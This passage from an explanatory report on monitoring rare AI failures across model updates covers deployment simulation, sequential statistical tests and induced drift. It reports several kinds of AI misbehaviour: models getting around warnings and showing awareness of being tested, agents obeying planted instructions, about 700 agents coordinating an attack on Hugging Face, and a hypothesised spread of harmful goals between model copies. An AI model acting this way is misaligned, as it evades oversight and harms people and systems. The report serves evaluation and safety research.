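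Awareness that Astra does not express could still explain some of the drop in flags. The judge may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relies largely on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. If the judge had caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, flags would have fallen by about this much even if both models misbehaved equally often. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Astra also did better in other tests. For example, it tried to get around a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

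Apollo Research tested Astra separately for deception and sabotage and found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Although WildChat and Petri rank models from different companies almost identically, WildChat identified the better of two GPT-5-series models only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

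In a companion analysis with more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't show that a rare rate has doubled. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original conversations predate that behaviour.

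The forecasts were worst for failures tied to agentic work, probably because WildChat contains few of the long tasks and tool calls in which they arise. Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In the main study, hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that chance could explain. In the companion analysis, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

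### Events too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would contain no such failure about 90% of the time. If an update made the failure ten times as common, a simulation of that size would still contain none 37% of the time.

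Their proposed remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for this. The evaluator divides past conversations into groups, simulates each group separately, and combines the results:

event rate = sum over groups of (group's share of traffic × event rate in the group).

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are risky and produce 90% of the severe events. If the overall rate is 0.1 severe events per million conversations, the rate among risky conversations is 90 per million. An evaluator who simulates 500,000 risky conversations and 500,000 others would expect 45 severe events in the first group and would almost certainly see none in the second. Multiplying the first group's rate by 0.001, the share of conversations that are risky, gives 0.09 per million, close to the true overall rate of 0.1.

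However, the other 99.9% of conversations remain almost unmeasured. By the rule of three, finding no events in 500,000 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 6 per million, 60 times the true overall rate. The remedy therefore works well when developers already know where to look for a risk. Williams and colleagues add that it would also fail if a new model had abilities that old conversations do not bring out, and recommend other tests for such risks.

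### Misalignment that spreads

Deployment simulation replays each conversation separately, so it would miss failures that spread from one conversation to another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread could make a model dangerous even if it was largely benign when released. A model might occasionally adopt a harmful goal during an unusually ambitious real task, which tests before release would probably not include. It could then spread the goal through shared code, memory files or web pages that other copies read. A more capable model might tamper with other copies' instructions or with the servers they run on.

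A simple model shows what this would do to the event rate. Let R be the average number of further events that each event causes. If R is below 1, each initial event leads to an average total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

events. The simulation measures only the initial ones, so the real rate would be twice the forecast if R is 0.5 and ten times the forecast if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the average has no limit until someone intervenes.

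Spread also makes counts less reliable. If the number of further events each event causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the variance of the total count is 1/(1 − R)² times that of the same expected number of independent events. The standard error is then twice as large for an R of 0.5 and ten times as large for an R of 0.9. Spread doesn't change the probability of at least one event, because every chain needs an initial event.

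There is little sign that R is large in ordinary chat. If GPT-5.4's misbehaviour had been affecting its later conversations, simulating the model on its own conversations should have given much higher rates than simulating it on GPT-5.2's conversations. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5, and changes in what users asked for could explain the difference. This evidence covers only the tracked categories over two weeks, in a product where most conversations have little contact with one another.

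Coding agents have more ways to influence each other. In one test, OpenAI gave agents access to a message board with planted instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The test measures whether an agent obeys a harmful message, but for R to be high, agents would also have to write such messages and other agents would have to find them.

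An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can do all of this outside a purpose-built test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Because the agents were in contact, treating these as 700 independent events would be a serious mistake. Some might have attacked without any messages, though, since they were all working on similar tasks. The incident also does not show that the agents acquired lasting harmful goals.

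Redwood Research gives an earlier example, a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. However, a shared cause, such as a change to the system prompt, can make many copies fail at once, so simultaneous failures alone do not establish spread.

Redwood Research considers it "quite unlikely right now" that misalignment will spread and become consistent, because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It expects the risk to grow as models improve and retain more information between tasks. It also thinks that with each gain in capability, the absence of spread in earlier models becomes weaker evidence that the next model won't show it, since those gains would make spread possible.

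Direct measurements are still scarce. OpenAI says the agent-to-agent figures in the Astra card don't cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same coding tool, although it noticed such communication in internal testing.

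## How should a rare rate be followed over many updates?

If the rate of severe outputs rises by 20% with each update, it will be about six times higher after ten updates, but a developer who compares each version only with the previous one will probably never notice. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting a single 20% rise requires a sample from each version large enough that about 430 severe outputs would be expected at the old rate. If the old rate is 1 in 100,000, that means 43 million outputs per version.

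Comparing the tenth update with the original takes far fewer outputs. The same formula gives 210,000 per version, which would produce about two expected events from the original. Counts this small should be compared with Fisher's exact test, which would detect the sixfold rise about 78% of the time. With the same number of outputs, a comparison of the ninth and tenth updates would detect the difference less than 8% of the time.

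A larger test detects the growth sooner. The rate has doubled by the fourth update, and testing 2.4 million outputs per version gives an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000.

### Which version to compare with

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It happens when a company tests each new drug only against the last accepted one, and each test allows the new drug to be slightly worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update passed if tests showed that at least one of its sensitivity and specificity was better than the reference version's, and that neither was more than 5 percentage points worse.

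In one simulation with two measures, each update lowered one by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every update looked like a reasonable trade, yet each measure lost a net 1.25 points every two updates. Under a policy of comparing each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended significantly below their starting values.

A fixed reference also has a weakness, because it can miss the loss of earlier gains. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing every update with the original version now gave the worst results, because the software could lose everything it had gained and still pass. Similarly, if an event rate falls from 10 to 2 in 100,000 and later climbs to 8, the latest version still looks better than the original, even though its rate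 has quadrupled from its lowest point.

Feng, Emerson and Simon propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. A developer tracking severe events could keep the original and a few later versions as references. Choosing the version with the lowest count as a reference is risky, because a low count is partly luck. If ten versions have the same true rate and each test expects five events, the lowest of the ten counts will average about two. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on fresh outputs.

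A reference that will be used for years is worth measuring thoroughly. If the evaluator knows the reference rate almost exactly, detecting a doubling takes about 12 expected events at the old rate instead of 24, so each new version needs half as many outputs. But an error in the reference rate affects every later comparison.

### Adding up small increases

Several slightly high counts in a row can be strong evidence of a rise even if none is significant alone. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds this evidence up. Hospitals often use such charts to monitor surgeons' results, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. For counts of rare events, the chart starts at zero and changes after each test:

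Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ ln r − nₜp₀(r − 1)).

Here kₜ is the number of severe events among the nₜ outputs of test t, p₀ is the reference rate, and r is the factor of increase the evaluator wants to catch, such as 2 for a doubling. Each test adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the count at the higher rate divided by its probability at the reference rate. The chart never falls below zero, so a run of good results can't offset a later rise.

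Suppose the reference rate is 1 in 100,000, each test has 200,000 outputs and r is 2. At the reference rate, each test would produce two events on average. Every event adds 0.69 to the chart, and every test subtracts 2. In this invented series, the true rate doubles after the third update.

| Update | Severe events | Chart value | Wealth in a betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
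| 3 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.55 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.32 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 3.86 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.33 | 30 |

(The last column belongs to a method explained below.)

If the rate stays at p₀, an alarm threshold of ln A gives an average of at least A tests before a false alarm. For an average of at least 100 tests, the threshold is 4.6, and the chart passes it at the eighth update. None of the individual counts is significant, since five or more events occur in about 5.3% of tests when the expected number is two. But the last five tests together contain 22 events, compared with the ten expected at the reference rate.

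The guaranteed average is conservative, and software such as Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* can calculate the actual one. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. In this example, the chart takes about six updates on average to detect a doubling of the rate. With a million outputs per version instead of 200,000, it would usually take no more than two updates.

The chart is sensitive to errors in p₀. With r set to 2, it tends to climb whenever the true rate is more than 1.44 times the assumed rate. If the assumed rate is 1 in 100,000 but the true rate is 1.5 in 100,000, the chart will eventually raise an alarm even if the model never changes. An evaluator who estimates p₀ from a sample expected to contain 20 events has about a 7% chance of underestimating it enough to cause such a false alarm. *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* addresses uncertainty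 in p₀. Updating p₀ after every version to correct the error would let slow growth go unnoticed again.

The evaluator also has to choose r in advance. MaxSPRT, a related method from medical safety surveillance, avoids this choice by using whichever increase best fits the total count so far. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets the MaxSPRT alarm threshold by simulating many series in which nothing changes.

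### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance and looks once. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises that rate, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Li (2026) measured the effect in *Who Drifted*, using streams of judge scores in which nothing had changed. A standard test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed for repeated looks raised one on 3%.

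Such tests are called anytime-valid. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with one unit and bets at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true, so in that case no strategy can make money on average. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An evaluator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however many times they check.

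For counts of severe events, one suitable bet gives a wealth of

r^K × e^(−Np₀(r − 1)),

where K is the total number of events so far and N the total number of outputs. Its logarithm is the value the CUSUM would have without the reset at zero. In the worked series the wealth reaches 30 at the eighth update, so this test also raises an alarm there.

*Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) traces intervals that stay valid at every sample size to Herbert Robbins and his collaborators, including Darling, Siegmund and Lai, but much of the theory is recent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* credits the betting interpretation to Shafer (2021), Vovk and Wang (2021), and Grünwald and colleagues (2024), and modern versions of these intervals to Howard and colleagues (2021). *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald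 and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field.

The betting test has a stronger guarantee than the CUSUM, which will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. But the gambler loses money while the rate stays the same. After 50 updates at the reference rate, the gambler in the example would typically have so little left that the test would need about 44 updates at the doubled rate to raise an alarm. One solution is to divide the initial money among several bets that start at different updates. With 12 equal bets, a bet that starts just before the rate rises has lost nothing, although it has to grow 240-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm on its own.

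*What Changed?* (2026) compared methods on simulated data streams and found that a betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. All these calculations assume independent outputs, but *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops versions for grouped data, such as several replies to one prompt.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies betting to comparisons between versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a classifier scores each reply for toxicity. A small neural network learns from past scores how the versions differ and bets on the next ones. The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the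 Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. It raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when both sets of replies came from the same model.

Evaluators can also avoid alarms over trivial changes by setting a tolerance, a size below which the test ignores differences. But if the test always compares each version with the one before it, many tolerable changes can add up to a large one.

The test works with so few prompts because the fine-tuning shifted the whole distribution of toxicity scores. If the rate of a severe event rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a sample of 4,000 replies from the new version would contain no such events 67% of the time, and the network would have almost nothing to learn from. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that general prompts do not activate.

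### False alarms across many categories

A developer who tracks 20 categories of severe event over 12 updates makes 240 comparisons. If nothing changes and each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 12 of them will be significant by chance.

For very rare events, an exact test produces fewer false alarms than its nominal rate. If each version produces two events on average, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only about 0.5% of the time. But the test has low power. If one version has no events, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant.

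False alarms also tend to cluster when every version is compared with the same reference sample. If that sample has unusually few events in one category by chance, later versions will keep looking worse in that category.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so each comparison uses a level of about 0.02%. Keeping 80% power then requires about 2.6 times as many outputs. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 takes 6.2 million outputs per version instead of 2.4 million, although the same outputs can be used for all 20 categories.

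This correction requires the evaluator to know how many updates there will be, whereas each betting test already allows for an unlimited number of checks. With 20 categories, raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 400 keeps the chance of any false alarm, in any category at any time, below 5%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon use an error budget instead. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test falls outside a window of recent rounds (15 in their simulations). Without a window, an endless series of tests would use up the budget, leaving later tests with almost no power. The window keeps later tests able to detect something, but it also allows more errors over the long run.

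A developer can also respond to every alarm with a new test. If each of the 12 false alarms is retested with fresh outputs from both versions, only about 0.6 on average will be significant again. A real change may also fail the second test, so that test needs enough outputs to make a miss unlikely.

### Rerunning old versions

An event rate can rise because the model changed, because users started sending different prompts, or because the judge changed. Developers can separate these causes by keeping old model versions, prompts and outputs, and changing one thing at a time. For example, if a developer measures 10 events per million outputs in January and 30 in June, they can start from the January setup and switch to the June judge, prompts and model one by one, measuring the rate after each switch.

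| Model version | Prompts | Judge | Events per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 10 |
| January | January | June | 15 |
| January | June | June | 25 |
| June | June | June | 30 |

The new judge accounts for a rise of 50%, the new prompts for 67% and the new model for only 20%. The developer only has to run the June judge on stored outputs to get the figure in the second row. The figure in the third row requires a working copy of the January model, which outside evaluators usually can't access once the provider retires it.

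The size of each effect can depend on the order of the steps. If the June model does especially badly on June prompts, the developer will see a smaller model effect on the January prompts than on the June ones. The developer can check for this by running both versions on both sets of prompts.

After an update, the developer should rerun the old model with the current serving software and settings, because event rates can vary even while the same model is deployed. Kaplan includes the unmodified model in every test session for this reason. Rerunning the old model helps separate the effect of the update from the effect of serving changes, but it doesn't remove sampling error. Detecting a 20% increase, from 25 to 30 events per million outputs, would take about 17 million outputs from each version.

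Frozen prompts become less useful over time because users' requests change and developers may train a model on the prompts they use to test it. A developer can replace some prompts each year and run the reference version on both the old and new sets to link the two series of results.

Li proposes checking the judge continuously. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of answers with human ratings, and the current judge repeatedly rescores them while it monitors new outputs. Because the answers and ratings are fixed, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. If this check raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set period after it, the evaluator attributes the change to the judge.

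In Li's main set-up, the judge rescored one of 200 fixed answers after every fifth new item. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. The check has to be fast enough to keep up with the main monitor. With only 50 fixed answers, rescored a quarter as often, the method wrongly blamed the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset in which only the judge had changed. (These runs used a simulated change in the judge and a shorter waiting period.)

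Li studied average quality scores, which shifted by several percentage points or more. When a judge labels rare events, a much smaller shift can matter, such as a rise in its false-positive rate from 0.100% to 0.108%. Detecting that rise would take a fixed set of at least 100,000 harmless answers, even if the judge's labels were otherwise the same each time.

### Testing with known amounts of drift

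Kaplan's study shows what a carefully checked test can detect with a few hundred replies per version. As with self-interest, comparing a model with itself rarely produced a false alarm, with 1 in 40 comparisons for accepting human oversight and none in 40 for harmful requests.

He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each fine-tuned model with a copy trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning. This comparison matters because training on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off.

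| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of aligned answers on the self-interest test. With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. But measurements of its internal activations changed steadily as the percentage of harmful training answers rose, and so did its answers with reasoning off. The fine-tuning had therefore changed the model even where its answers looked normal.

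In a separate experiment at 75% harmful, at most 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the shift from 21 points to 5. The model did not seem to be covering up bad intentions, since its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect again.

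The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 points on self-interest and 11 to 23 points on harmful requests. The self-interest test was most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, because its answers were aligned about 95% of the time and so varied little. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. The classifier caused only 2 to 16% of the noise, so Kaplan concludes adding questions would help more than improving the classifier.

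An overall score would not have shown the drift. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, training on harmful answers changed the combined score by −2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. The score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the second result was borderline. Kaplan selected these two tendencies because they had moved the most, which tends to exaggerate an effect, so he wrote new questions for the main study. On those questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

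Kaplan is the study's only author. He tested two small open models and induced the drift deliberately. The study includes neither a provider's ordinary updates nor a model that hides its drift on purpose. Most of the fine-tunes come from a single training run. The questions also received an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, though answers to the most test-like questions did not drift less than answers to the others.

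Kaplan's test is also far too coarse for the rarest events. A change of 3 percentage points is 3,000 events per 100,000 outputs. The self-interest test collects 360 replies per version. If severe events occurred at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding at least one in those replies would be 0.4%. If the rate rose tenfold, the chance would still be only 3.5%.

Kaplan recommends questions on which the model starts well away from 0% and 100% aligned, because they can show a shift in either direction. Such questions could warn of a rise in severe events only if ordinary and severe misbehaviour rise together, which Kaplan's experiments don't test. A developer could test this by counting severe events in the fine-tuned versions, where the harmful training may have made such events common enough to measure.
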